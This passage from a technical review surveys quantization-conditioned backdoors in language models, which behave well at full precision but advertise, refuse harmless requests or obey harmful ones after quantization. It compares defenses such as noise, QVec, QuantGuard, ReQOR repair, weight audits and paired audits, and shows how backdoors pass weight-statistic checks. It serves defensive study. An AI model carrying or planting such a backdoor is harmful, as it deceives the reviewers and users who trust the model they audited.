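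The direction of the move matters. Yang and colleagues shuffled the residuals within each layer, which kept their sizes but assigned them to the wrong weights. The defense then worked best at α of about 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the true residuals, so it had to change the model much more.

On Gemma-2B, QVec reduced the share of answers containing advertising from 80–93% to 0.07% with all three formats tested. Against unwanted refusals, it did better than noise with LLM.int8() (3.4% compared with 7.2%) and about as well with NF4. With FP4, it did worse than noise, reducing refusals from 60.7% to 10.3%, while noise reduced them to 3.73%.

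QVec's published procedure for choosing α requires examples of the attack, although the paper presents QVec as needing none and its threat model gives the defender none. The procedure finds the values of α that keep the model accurate, then selects the one with the lowest attack success, which a defender cannot measure without such examples.

The researchers also tested QVec against an adaptive attacker who planted very large weights to widen the rounding intervals. On an image classifier at 8 bits, these weights lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 61%, and QVec still reduced attack success from 91.87% to 7.96%. On Gemma-2B, where the large weights did little harm to performance, QVec reduced advertising from 89.7% to 0.33%.

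*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces QuantGuard, which is closer to EFRAP. It learns which roundings to reverse, starting from the size of the rounding errors, while keeping the model's output probabilities and weights close to the originals. It adjusts the weights before quantization, so the quantization software doesn't have to change. QuantGuard needs a small set of ordinary prompts and no attack feedback, but it has to run an optimization for every model. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduced the effects of three kinds of attack on six models to about the level seen in clean models.

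The same group's FlipGuard avoids the optimization by directly modifying the weights that have large rounding errors. According to *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), FlipGuard, QVec and random noise all rely on attack feedback to choose their settings.

### A comparison on four language models

Seo and colleagues tested these defenses under the same conditions, along with their own, ReQOR, which restores part of the original computation and is discussed in the next section. They left out EFRAP, which assumes a fixed image as input. A language model reads its own earlier output, so small errors can accumulate from one token to the next.

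The comparison covers four models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights and three attacks: Egashira and colleagues' 2024 attack, Song and colleagues' 2026 attack, and Q-Misalign, a 2025 attack whose effect survives further training. Each attack planted three behaviors in separate copies of the models: naming a fast-food chain, refusing harmless requests, and complying with harmful ones. The researchers quantized the attacked models with LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 and tested each behavior with 150 prompts. They kept each defense's settings the same throughout, so no defense was tuned to a particular attack.

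This gives 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior, each with a success rate averaged over the formats. The second column below is the plain average of those 36 rates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with the undefended quantized models.

| Defense | Average attack success | Highest of 36 | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
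| None | 53.4% | 100% | – |
| Noise of 0.001 | 1.0% | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 7.4% | 47.6% | +0.5 to +2.7 |
| QVec | 0.9% | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| FlipGuard | 6.7% | 33.1% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 |

Random noise of 0.001 did about as well as the more elaborate methods, but the researchers knew from earlier work that this level works well against such attacks. A defender who chose by MMLU score would have picked 0.0001, because all four models scored higher with it. At that level, in the worst case, the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

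QVec stopped attacks most reliably, but it also did the most damage to the models' general knowledge. A defender with attack examples might have found a less damaging setting for each model.

QuantGuard preserved knowledge well and left attack success below 4% in 35 of the 36 combinations. The exception was jailbreaking Gemma-2-2B with Song and colleagues' attack, where 63% of harmful requests still succeeded. That figure covers only the two 4-bit formats, because the model prepared for the 8-bit test already complied with two thirds of harmful requests at full precision. Noise of 0.001, QVec and FlipGuard each reduced the success rate in the same case to zero. An average over many tests is therefore poor evidence that a defense has cleaned a particular model, and a defender without attack examples would not have noticed the failure.

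The three attacks in the table hide harmful behavior by adjusting weights within their rounding intervals. Seo and colleagues also tried the outlier attack of Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, in which a few very large weights make their neighbors round to zero. In the eight configurations where this attack worked, it succeeded 68.17% of the time without a defense. The rate was 58.67% with noise of 0.001, 65.58% with QVec and 69.42% with QuantGuard, so none of these defenses gave useful protection.

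The block of four weights in the previous section helps to explain why. The weight of 0.06 became zero because every weight between −0.10 and 0.10 was rounded to zero. To round to a different value, it would have to move by 0.04, forty times the standard deviation of the noise. QuantGuard can choose between the allowed values on either side of a weight, but an outlier spreads those values far apart, so both choices may be bad. Seo and colleagues likewise suggest that adjusting rounding directions is not enough when the attack distorts the set of allowed values itself.

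QVec had passed its own test against planted large weights, but that test only added them to an attack that still relied on small residuals. Zhan and colleagues made large weights the main mechanism.

Noise of a fixed size works until an attacker widens the intervals. Similarly, an attacker can defeat a fixed-width bicubic kernel in image scaling by choosing a larger source image. Egashira and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could train models to have smaller weights, which would narrow the intervals. This might help if an attacker starts from such a model and leaves the scales alone, but not if the attacker puts large weights back.

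### Switching to another quantizer

A defender could use a quantization method that the attacker did not expect instead of modifying one. The earlier results of Dardini and colleagues show that this is unreliable. In one of their translation models, switching from the planned 8-bit format to FP4 removed nearly all the swapped terms, but switching to NF4 left them in 46% of cases.

Even a good result of this kind depends on the attacker not knowing which rounding method the user will apply. The intervals of different methods overlap, and a weight in the overlap rounds as planned with all of them. The 2024 attack on language models used this overlap to cover three formats at once.

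Quantization methods designed to lose less accuracy are not reliably safer. Li and colleagues tested three of them on image classifiers, and each stopped some attacks but missed others. One method reduced the success rate of an 8-bit attack to 2.41% but left another attack at 99.12%, and at 4 bits it made the network unusable.

A more complicated method is not necessarily safer, even though its intervals are harder to calculate. Egashira and colleagues note in their 2025 work on GGUF that earlier attacks could not handle methods of that complexity. Their attack succeeded against nine k-quant types, and they concluded that complexity alone is not a sufficient defense. The outlier attack has since targeted GPTQ as well. Switching therefore helps mainly against attackers who did not plan for the new method.

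### How far the comparison with area scaling holds

The argument for area scaling covers every attacker. To shift a block's average by some amount, an attacker must change its pixels by that amount on average, whatever the picture shows.

Random noise comes closest to such an argument. If the noise has a standard deviation of at least half the interval's width, a weight's average value after rounding is almost exactly its original value, wherever the attacker placed it. But the model may not tolerate that much noise. For NF4's average interval in Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.0035, which is between the level that left Phi-2 unharmed and the level that ruined it. Weaker noise was enough against most attacks in the comparison, but that result is experimental and applies only to those attacks.

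Rounding weights also differs from scaling images in a way that no rounding rule can remove, because similar weights do not guarantee similar behavior. Area scaling keeps the small image similar to the large one, which is enough for a reviewer who wants to know what the picture shows. Quantized weights are already similar to the originals, since simple rounding to evenly spaced values moves no weight by more than half a step. The attacks still work because a model's behavior depends on the combined effect of billions of these small differences.

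EFRAP and QuantGuard address this by comparing outputs as well as weights, but they compare outputs only on ordinary inputs. EFRAP's second term keeps a classifier accurate on calibration images but does not directly limit its output on an image with a trigger. The evidence for these methods, and for QVec, is experimental.

Only some of those experiments included adaptive attackers. EFRAP and QVec each withstood attacks that their own inventors designed against them. The 2024 test of noise did not include an attacker who expected the noise, and the abstract of *Breaking the Rounding Trap* does not mention an adaptive attacker for QuantGuard. In image scaling, the median filter also withstood its inventors' adaptive attacks in 2020, but Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz found a way to weaken it in 2021.

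## Restoring the original computation, the counterpart of pixel reconstruction

The median filter stops image-scaling attacks by using neighboring pixels that the attacker left alone to rebuild the pixels that control the small image. In a quantized model, the attacker may have changed every weight, so a defender can't rely on untouched weights in the same way. But the attacker had to make the full-precision model behave well to pass review. A defender who has that model can use its computation as a reference and correct the quantized model where the two disagree.

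Adding back the entire rounding error would cancel the memory savings of quantization, so the defender has to choose which part to restore.

### Repairs designed for accuracy

Researchers first studied this choice as a way to recover the accuracy that quantization costs. A language model consists largely of *modules* that multiply a list of input numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. The full-precision output is *xW* and the quantized output is *xQ*(*W*). Error-reconstruction methods keep the quantized weights and add a small correction at higher precision:

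*y* = *xQ*(*W*) + (*xA*)*B*

The table *A* reduces the input to *k* numbers, and *B* spreads those over the module's outputs. The number *k* is the *rank* of the correction. A low-rank correction adds little computation. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *LQER*, calculate how much it adds for the large modules of a model with 175 billion weights. By their formula, a correction of rank 32 adds about 0.3% to the multiplications.

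The usual way to find *A* and *B* is *singular value decomposition*, which splits a table of numbers into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. Keeping the first *k* directions gives the closest approximation of rank *k*, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem.

The simplest methods apply this to the weight error, *W* − *Q*(*W*). Rounding errors look almost random, so no small set of directions accounts for most of them. On a 3-bit model whose internal states are 2,048 numbers long, this approach needed a rank of about 600 to predict text almost as well as the original model. LQER's improved version, L²QER, first multiplies each row of the error by the typical size of its input, so that errors on large inputs count for more. It needed a rank of only about 64.

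*QERA* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a smaller weight error does not guarantee a smaller error in the model's output. It derived the best correction for a module's outputs, which also accounts for correlations between inputs, whereas L²QER treats each input separately. Both papers measured accuracy, and neither tested an attack.

### Giving both versions the same input

ReQOR, the defense that Seo and colleagues developed, uses the same kind of correction for security. Its starting point is that errors accumulate. If a defender runs both models on one prompt and compares their outputs at the twentieth module, the difference includes whatever went wrong in the first nineteen. Let *x*<sub>F</sub> and *x*<sub>Q</sub> be the inputs that a module receives in the full-precision and quantized models. Then

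*x*<sub>F</sub>*W* − *x*<sub>Q</sub>*Q*(*W*) = *x*<sub>Q</sub>(*W* − *Q*(*W*)) + (*x*<sub>F</sub> − *x*<sub>Q</sub>)*W*

The first term on the right comes from rounding this module, and the second comes from earlier modules. To isolate the first term, ReQOR gives both versions of the module the same input, *x*<sub>Q</sub>, taken from a run of the quantized model. Seo and colleagues call the resulting difference in outputs the *same-state operator discrepancy*. The repair has four steps:

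1. Give the quantized model 50 ordinary prompts, let it write up to 16 tokens in reply to each, and record the inputs that reach every module.
2. Compute each module's output for each recorded input with the original and the quantized weights. Subtract one from the other and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix *C*.
3. Decompose *C* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ and keep the first *r* columns of *V* as a matrix *B*. These columns are the directions in which rounding shifts the module's output most.
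4. Restore the full-precision output along those directions and leave the rest as it is:

*y* = *xQ*(*W*) + *x*(*W* − *Q*(*W*))*BB*ᵀ

Multiplying by *BB*ᵀ keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and drops everything else. The defender can compute *K* = (*W* − *Q*(*W*))*B* once and store it, which gives

*y* = *xQ*(*W*) + (*xK*)*B*ᵀ

This has the same form as the accuracy repairs. The finished model is the quantized weights plus a small adapter, and it runs without the full-precision file. The adapter has to stay separate because merging it into the quantized weights would require rounding them again.

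Restoring every direction found in step 3 is called *full-span* repair. The cheaper version in the tests restores 32 directions per module.

### An example with two inputs and two outputs

Suppose a module takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

- output 1 = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.23*x*₂
- output 2 = 0.13*x*₁ + 0.56*x*₂

Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 changes them to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The discrepancy is therefore 0.04*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ in the first output and 0.03*x*₁ − 0.04*x*₂ in the second.

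If the defender records two inputs, (10, 1) and (10, −1), the discrepancies are (0.43, 0.26) and (0.37, 0.34). They point in similar directions, and singular value decomposition finds that (0.8, 0.6) accounts for 99% of their combined squared size. To restore this one direction, the adapter multiplies *x*₁ by 0.05, then adds 0.8 times the result to the first output and 0.6 times the result to the second. For the input (10, 1), this gives:

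| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 3.63 | 1.86 |
| Quantized | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| Repaired along one direction | 3.60 | 1.90 |

The length of the error falls from 0.50 to 0.05. Restoring the second direction as well would remove it completely.

The weight errors attached to *x*₁ (0.04 and 0.03) are as large overall as those attached to *x*₂ (0.03 and −0.04), so the errors alone are not enough to determine which direction to restore. The first direction matters more only because *x*₁ is ten times larger than *x*₂ in the recorded inputs.

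### Results on language models

Seo and colleagues tested ReQOR in the previous section's comparison, with 36 combinations of model, attack and unwanted behavior. They also adapted L²QER to the same quantization formats, at rank 32 and with the same 50 prompts. The averages below weight all 36 combinations equally.

| Repair | Average attack success | Highest of 36 | Change on MMLU, in points | Average model size |
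|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 100% | – | 2.81 GiB |
| L²QER, rank 32 | 19.7% | 60.9% | +1.1 to +3.0 | 2.90 GiB |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 1.7% | 11.8% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 2.90 GiB |
| ReQOR, full-span | 0.9% | 11.3% | +0.89 to +3.20 | 4.90 GiB |

Full-span repair left attack success below 4% in 34 of the 36 combinations. Random noise of 0.001 did about as well, leaving average attack success at 1.0%, but it lowered MMLU scores on three of the four models. ReQOR raised them on all four. It also raised the average score of clean models from 59.25% to 60.70%, so a defender can apply it without knowing whether a model contains a backdoor.

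Full-span repair improves security but uses a lot of memory. The models averaged 9.74 GiB at full precision (32 bits per weight), so a 16-bit copy would take about 4.87 GiB, slightly less than the quantized model with its full-span adapter. Anyone with enough memory for both the quantized model and the adapter could run the 16-bit model instead and avoid quantization.

The rank-32 version is more practical, since it adds only about 3.2% to the model's size. Collecting fewer inputs also shrinks the adapter, because it reveals fewer directions to restore. In tests of Egashira and colleagues' 2024 attack on Qwen2.5-3B, full-span repair with 10 prompts needed an adapter of about 570 MiB and left attack success at 0.81%. With 100 prompts, the adapter grew to 4,950 MiB and attack success was 0.59%.

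ReQOR's clearest advantage was against the outlier attack of Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, which noise, QVec and QuantGuard had barely affected. The attack causes weights to round to zero in a module that had suppressed the harmful behavior. ReQOR can restore the module's original computation because its correction isn't limited to the quantizer's allowed values. It cut average attack success from 68.17% to 6.92% at rank 32 and to 0.33% with full-span repair. At rank 32, however, 22.00% of harmful requests still succeeded with NF4 and 28.67% with FP4 on Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model tested.

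A repaired model also doesn't always behave like its reference. The worst full-span result came from Song and colleagues' refusal attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B with LLM.int8(), where the repaired model refused 30.67% of harmless requests and the full-precision model refused none. After their jailbreaking attack on Qwen2.5-3B, the full-precision models complied with 14.89% of harmful requests on average, but the repaired models complied with none. ReQOR matches the original module exactly along the restored directions, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole model will give the same answers.

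### Why better accuracy did not mean better security

L²QER raised MMLU scores about as much as ReQOR did, and on Gemma-2-2B it raised them more. But with L²QER, jailbreaks still succeeded 29% to 59% of the time in 11 of the 12 model-attack pairs. A defender who compared the two repairs only by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer ReQOR.

In one case L²QER strengthened an attack. Song and colleagues' refusal attack had barely worked on Qwen2.5-1.5B in FP4 format, where the model refused 1.33% of harmless requests. With the L²QER repair, it refused 81.33%. Crude rounding may have damaged the planted behavior along with the model's other abilities, and the repair may have restored both.

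Seo and colleagues prove that ReQOR gives the same correction as the exact version of QERA and another accuracy method, EoRA, if all three use the same recorded inputs and those inputs are varied enough. All three look for the correction of a given rank that brings a module's outputs closest to their full-precision values on those inputs. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the best correction keeps the leading directions of *C*.

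The methods differ in where the inputs come from and how they handle a small sample. Seo and colleagues compared them on one jailbreaking attack against an 8-bit Gemma-2-2B, restoring one direction in each module. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 90.67% of the time.

| Method | Inputs from the full-precision model | Inputs from the quantized model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| ReQOR | 6.67% | 0% |
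| QERA, exact | 6.67% | 0% |
| EoRA | 20.00% | 8.00% |
| QERA, approximate | 44.67% | 42.67% |

Recording inputs from the quantized model helped the first three methods. Users will run that model, and its modules may receive inputs that never occur at full precision. The approximate version of QERA did badly with inputs from either model. Like L²QER, it ignores how inputs vary together, and Seo and colleagues suggest that this makes it miss directions that matter for the attack. But this is a single case at the lowest possible rank. With 32 directions, L²QER also reduced this attack to zero, so the table doesn't fully explain L²QER's failures elsewhere.

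Another experiment tested whether the choice of directions matters, using three combinations of model, attack and behavior. Restoring the 32 leading directions stopped all three attacks completely. Restoring 32 random directions from the same space left average success rates of 12%, 64% and 85%, not far below the rates without a defense. Restoring the leading directions works so well partly because the attacks concentrate the error in them. In attacked models, the first direction accounted for 32% to 40% of the squared discrepancy, compared with 16% to 25% in clean ones. *ASER* (2024), a paper on accuracy, had already found a milder form of this pattern in ordinary models, where the error in a module's output has a few large components and a long tail of small ones.

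These three combinations were fairly easy, however, since L²QER left at most 3.11% attack success in each. Results depended more on the calibration data in two harder combinations. When Seo and colleagues replaced general instructions with conversations, math problems or programming tasks, rank-32 repair left between 1.78% and 10.89% attack success, depending on the combination and the data. Full-span repair left at most 1.56%.

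### Correcting image classifiers

A defense for image classifiers had used the same reference two years earlier. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, found that quantization shifts the outputs of the parts of a network most involved in a backdoor, even on ordinary images, and more on images with the trigger. A defender can therefore find part of the damage without knowing the trigger.

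Their method adjusts the weights of the quantized network, layer by layer, until each layer's outputs match those of the full-precision network. It uses unlabeled images amounting to 5% of the training data. It also slightly alters the inputs to each layer, guided by averages that many image networks store during training. These averages are partly shaped by images with the trigger, because the attacker's training data included them.

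Across twelve tests on two image collections, attack success fell from at least 96% to at most 2.08%, and accuracy on clean images rose every time. Ordinary retraining on clean images was much less reliable. Against one of the three attacks, it left success rates above 95%, probably because the network already classified clean images well and so retraining changed it little.

### When the reference is missing or harmful

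Like the defenses that change rounding, all these repairs need the full-precision model, so someone who downloads only a 4-bit GGUF file cannot use them. The file's creator could repair it and distribute the adapter with it, but users would need software that can run both together. Seo and colleagues tested only LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, so ReQOR's effect on GGUF's k-quants is unknown.

The defender must also be able to trust the full-precision model's behavior. ReQOR assumes that the supplier of the weights may be an attacker, but that the model behaves well until someone quantizes it. An ordinary backdoor breaks this assumption because it works at every precision. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) trained an image classifier with such a backdoor as a control, and the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time at 32 bits and more than 90% at 8 bits. Bringing the 8-bit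 version closer to the 32-bit one would preserve the backdoor.

ReQOR's test data includes a case of this. In the 8-bit test of Song and colleagues' jailbreaking attack, Gemma-2-2B already complied with 66.67% of harmful requests at full precision, and the quantized model complied with 70.67% after full-span repair. ReQOR's averages exclude this case, but a defender who skipped the review would not know to exclude it.

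Repair makes a review of the original model more relevant to the version people use, but it can't replace that review. If the reviewer missed a problem at full precision, the repair will tend to carry it over.

### Attackers who expect the repair

Seo and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. They note that the attacks in their study ignore the internal states that the defense relies on, and that a future attack might keep the discrepancy small on ordinary inputs. The two-input example shows why this would be a problem. If *x*₂ is close to zero for every ordinary prompt but large for some unusual one, the recorded inputs provide almost no information about the errors attached to *x*₂, and repair along the first direction leaves those errors in place.

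The behaviors in the study may also have been easier to catch than some others. Two of them, advertising and refusing harmless requests, appear in replies to ordinary prompts, so the quantized model was probably misbehaving in some of the replies that the defense recorded. Jailbreaking is a stricter test because none of the 50 prompts was harmful, and full-span repair still worked well against it. None of the attacks needed a separate trigger, unlike Liu and Yan's attack on AI agents, which stays dormant after quantization until a trigger appears in the text. Ordinary calibration prompts would not contain that trigger.

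The study of image classifiers did include an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues trained a backdoored network to keep each layer's outputs similar before and after quantization, so that the defense would have little to correct. The attack succeeded 99.61% of the time without the defense and 1.65% with it. The researchers attribute the drop to the stored training averages, which let the defense approximate the effect of trigger images without access to them. ReQOR has no equivalent source of information about the attacker's inputs, so this result is weak evidence that ReQOR would withstand a similar attack.

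## Comparing the two versions to find a mismatch

A defender can check whether the reviewed and deployed versions match, instead of changing how a model is quantized or repairing the result. Image detectors such as the one by Kim and colleagues do this by shrinking an image, enlarging it again and measuring how much it differs from the original.

One direct way to compare the two versions of a model is to quantize its weights, convert them back and measure how far they moved. Liu and Yan did this with AI agents they had altered to misuse tools only after quantization. The rounding error, relative to the size of the weights, was 0.094 for both the attacked model and the clean one it came from. The attack works even though rounding moves the weights no further than usual, so a defender has to look for subtler traces in the weights or run both versions and compare their behavior.

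### Looking for traces in the weights

A quantization-conditioned backdoor depends on where weights lie within their rounding intervals. If an attacker had to push weights toward the edges of these intervals, an auditor could count how many lie close to an edge. The toy model would fail this check because its hundred weights of 0.26 all lie 0.01 from the edge of their interval at 0.25. If the weights were scattered at random, only about 20% would be that close to an edge.

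Liu and Yan ran this check and several others on two attacked models, Hammer2.1-1.5B and Qwen3.5-4B. The table gives representative values.

| Statistic | What an unusual value might reveal | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights very near a rounding boundary | Weights pushed toward the edges | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Share of the largest singular value | A change concentrated in one direction | 0.105 | 0.105 |
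| Kurtosis | Unusually many extreme weights | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| Relative quantization error | Unusually large rounding errors | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Liu and Yan report that every statistic matched the clean model's to three or four significant figures. The attack must keep each weight in its interval but can put it anywhere inside. In a large model, the changes can also be tiny. The toy model's rounding errors add up to 4, or 0.04 per weight. Across a hundred thousand weights, a shift of only 0.00004 each, or 0.04% of the interval's width, gives the same total, so the share of weights near an edge barely changes. In the attacked agents, the change that carried the backdoor was about 3% of the weights' overall size, spread over hundreds of millions of weights.

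Li and colleagues, who hid an attack in an adapter for a trusted model, also found little trace of it in the weights. They compared the attacked adapters with the unaltered ones on three standard measures of size and structure, and each measure differed by less than 1%.

These results cover attacks that spread small changes over many weights. The outlier attack described earlier relies on a few very large weights, so a check for extreme values might detect it. But some ordinary models also have many large weights, and the check would have to distinguish them from attacked models.

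### Comparing with a trusted original

An auditor who has a trusted original can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to reveal changes too small to affect overall statistics. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on ordinary backdoors, which don't depend on quantization. In one version of Phi-2, Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%. The altered model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at every position tested in eight reference prompts. But comparing the weights revealed an outlier 226 standard deviations from the average.

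The comparison is much less useful when the publisher has openly fine-tuned the model, because its weights are then supposed to differ from the original's. Tanveer compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with their shared original:

| Version | Weight tables changed | Largest outlier, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from direct edits to the weights | 3 | 20.43 |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | 196 | 14.64 |
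| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.08 |

The detection rule flagged all three. Tanveer used the same fine-tuning method for the harmless and poisoned versions, so the similar changes to their weights are unsurprising. The test had only one example of each kind, so another way of comparing weights might still separate them. Liu and Yan also state that their attacked agents look like harmless fine-tunes when compared with a clean original, but they give no figures.

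Often there is no trusted original, for example when an attacker trains and publishes a model and is the only source of its weights. Tanveer built a scanner that can work without a reference by searching for trigger tokens, measuring internal activity and inspecting outputs. In a test on 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it can produce evidence that a model is backdoored, but it did not clear any of the clean ones. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models, so it might do worse on new ones.

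### Running both versions on the same prompts

A *paired audit* runs the same tests on both versions and examines where they differ. Li and colleagues proposed one for adapters, with these steps:

1. Collect test prompts with known correct answers and sort them into groups, for example by correct answer.
2. Give every prompt to the full-precision and quantized versions, with identical wording and settings and with random sampling switched off.
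3. In each group, count the prompts that the full-precision version answered correctly and the quantized version answered wrongly. Unreadable answers count as wrong.
4. Divide this count by the number of prompts in the group, and reject the model if the result exceeds a set tolerance in any group.

In symbols, if group *c* has *n*<sub>c</sub> prompts and *k*<sub>c</sub> of them go from right to wrong, the audit rejects the model when

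*k*<sub>c</sub>/*n*<sub>c</sub> > δ<sub>c</sub>

for at least one group, where δ<sub>c</sub> is the tolerance. Answers that go from wrong to right do not offset new errors.

The groups matter because an overall score can hide the attack. On inputs outside the attacked category, the altered content-safety adapter scored 94.40 out of 100 after NF4 quantization, compared with 90.23 for the unaltered one. A defender who looked only at that score would have preferred the altered adapter.

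Li and colleagues tested the audit on their three tasks with five 4-bit quantization methods. They used two groups of prompts for content safety, nine for financial news and eight for function choice. Each group had 60 prompts, which the attacker had not used in training. The tolerance was 12.5% for content safety and 50% for the other two tasks. They repeated the audit with 100 batches of prompts for each combination of task and method.

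| Task | Attacked adapter rejected | Unaltered adapter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 99% with GPTQ, 100% with the other four | 0% |
| Financial news | 100% | 4% with AWQ, 0% with the other four |
| Function choice | 100% | 1% with AWQ, 0% with the other four |

The results are very good, but each task had only one attacked adapter and one unaltered one. The 100 batches therefore show how much the outcome depends on the choice of prompts, not how much it varies between adapters. Another harmless adapter might fail the audit every time.

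The attack was also fairly easy to find, because it affected a whole category of inputs and needed no trigger. A narrower attack could pass even the 12.5% limit, for example by changing every answer from right to wrong in a tenth of one group and none elsewhere.

Li and colleagues let the defender choose the tolerance. Image researchers set theirs by measuring how often clean photographs raised false alarms, and the same method should work here. A defender could quantize several trusted models for the same task, run the audit on each, and set the tolerance just above the differences found. For some tasks this tolerance would have to be high. AWQ lowered the unaltered financial adapter's score from 95.58 to 78.74, while GPTQ barely changed it, to 95.78. Each false alarm in the financial task means that quantization alone changed more than 30 of 60 answers from right to wrong in at least one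 group.

The audit also has to use the same quantization method that users will use. For one of the translation models that Dardini and colleagues attacked, an auditor who tested only a 4-bit version would have badly underestimated the danger to 8-bit users.

A defender may be able to repair an adapter that fails. Li and colleagues retrained the attacked adapters on the quantized model with up to 256 trusted examples per task, which reduced average attack success from 75–99% to at most 5.93%. Deleting the smallest 10% of the adapters' weights changed average attack success by less than half a percentage point.

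### Mismatches without an attacker

Quantization done without malicious intent can also bring back behavior that a developer tried to remove. *Machine unlearning* is further training that aims to remove the influence of particular data, such as copyrighted books or private information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models after unlearning. When the unlearning methods were designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

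In one test, models continued passages from the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely their continuations matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned with preference optimization | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

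Gradient ascent makes the correct continuation less likely, and preference optimization treats it as an answer to avoid. At full precision, both unlearned models look much like the one trained without the novels. At 4 bits, they come close to the model before unlearning, while the model trained without the novels barely changes. The unlearned models therefore still contained the knowledge, but the full-precision test missed it.

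This happens because of the same many-to-one rounding that attackers exploit. Unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging other abilities, so most weights still round to the same 4-bit values as before. At 8 bits the intervals are one sixteenth as wide, so more of the changes survive rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changes each weight in Llama-3.1-8B by around 0.000001, while NF4's intervals are about 0.00084 wide. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, only about one in 840 moves to a different 4-bit value.

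The result resembles a quantization-conditioned backdoor that arose by accident. The model would probably fail a paired audit that included questions about the removed material, and it should, because users would get something the reviewer had not approved. But the failure would not be evidence that anyone had tampered with the model.

Later work found the same problem with other unlearning methods. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forgotten content came back when the model was quantized to 4 bits but not to 8, and no method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to quantization.

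*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial fix, which simulates rounding during unlearning and updates only some of the layers. In one test on news articles, this method lowered a 4-bit model's score on knowledge the model should have forgotten from 53.7 to 29.3, but the score on knowledge it should have kept also fell, from 48.8 to 31.6. Unlearned knowledge does not always return after quantization. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept verbatim recall at 5.79 for news articles and 0.87 for books after 4-bit quantization.

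Quantization also removes knowledge that a model should keep. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained without the novels scored 74.5 on questions about related material at full precision but 62.0 at 4 bits. An audit that treated every lost answer as suspicious would also reject this model.

A test that only checks whether two versions produce different text is even harder to interpret. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises. The test collects answers from both models and estimates whether they come from the same distribution. With about ten answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4%, so it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. Of 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

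This kind of test was much weaker in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which compared original models with 8-bit versions. For smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. Two copies of the same model could also look different if they ran on different software. The test could therefore flag a harmless software change, and it might miss a harmful change confined to a few topics.

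### What a sample of prompts can miss

An image detector can compare two versions of an image in full, because an image has a fixed number of pixels. A model's behavior includes its response to every possible prompt, and an auditor can try only some of those prompts.

Suppose a backdoor appears on one prompt in 10,000. The chance that a test of *n* random prompts misses it completely is

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>

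| Random prompts | Chance of missing the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

The auditor has to run every prompt on both versions, so reaching a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once takes about 60,000 runs. This estimate assumes that the trigger occurs in ordinary prompts. If the attacker chose a phrase that nobody would write by accident, random prompts will almost never contain it.

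Seeing the behavior once may not be enough either. If ordinary quantization changes 1% of answers, one bad answer in 1,000 will be among about ten other changed answers, and any tolerance that accepts clean models will also accept this model. The auditor therefore has to read the changed answers as well as count them.

Sampling works well against behavior that appears often. In the earlier experiments with GGUF files, the weakest version of the advertising attack affected 23.9% of answers. A test of twenty random prompts would miss the attack only about 0.4% of the time.

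Auditors can also improve their chances by choosing prompts deliberately. Dardini and colleagues suggest concentrating on terms where a mistake would be dangerous, such as the words for friend and foe in a military translation. If a backdoor appears on one prompt in 10,000 overall but on one in 100 within a sensitive topic, an auditor who tests 1,000 prompts on that topic would miss it only about 0.004% of the time. Liu and Yan recommend both comparing the two versions and searching for triggers, but did not measure how often this combination would succeed.

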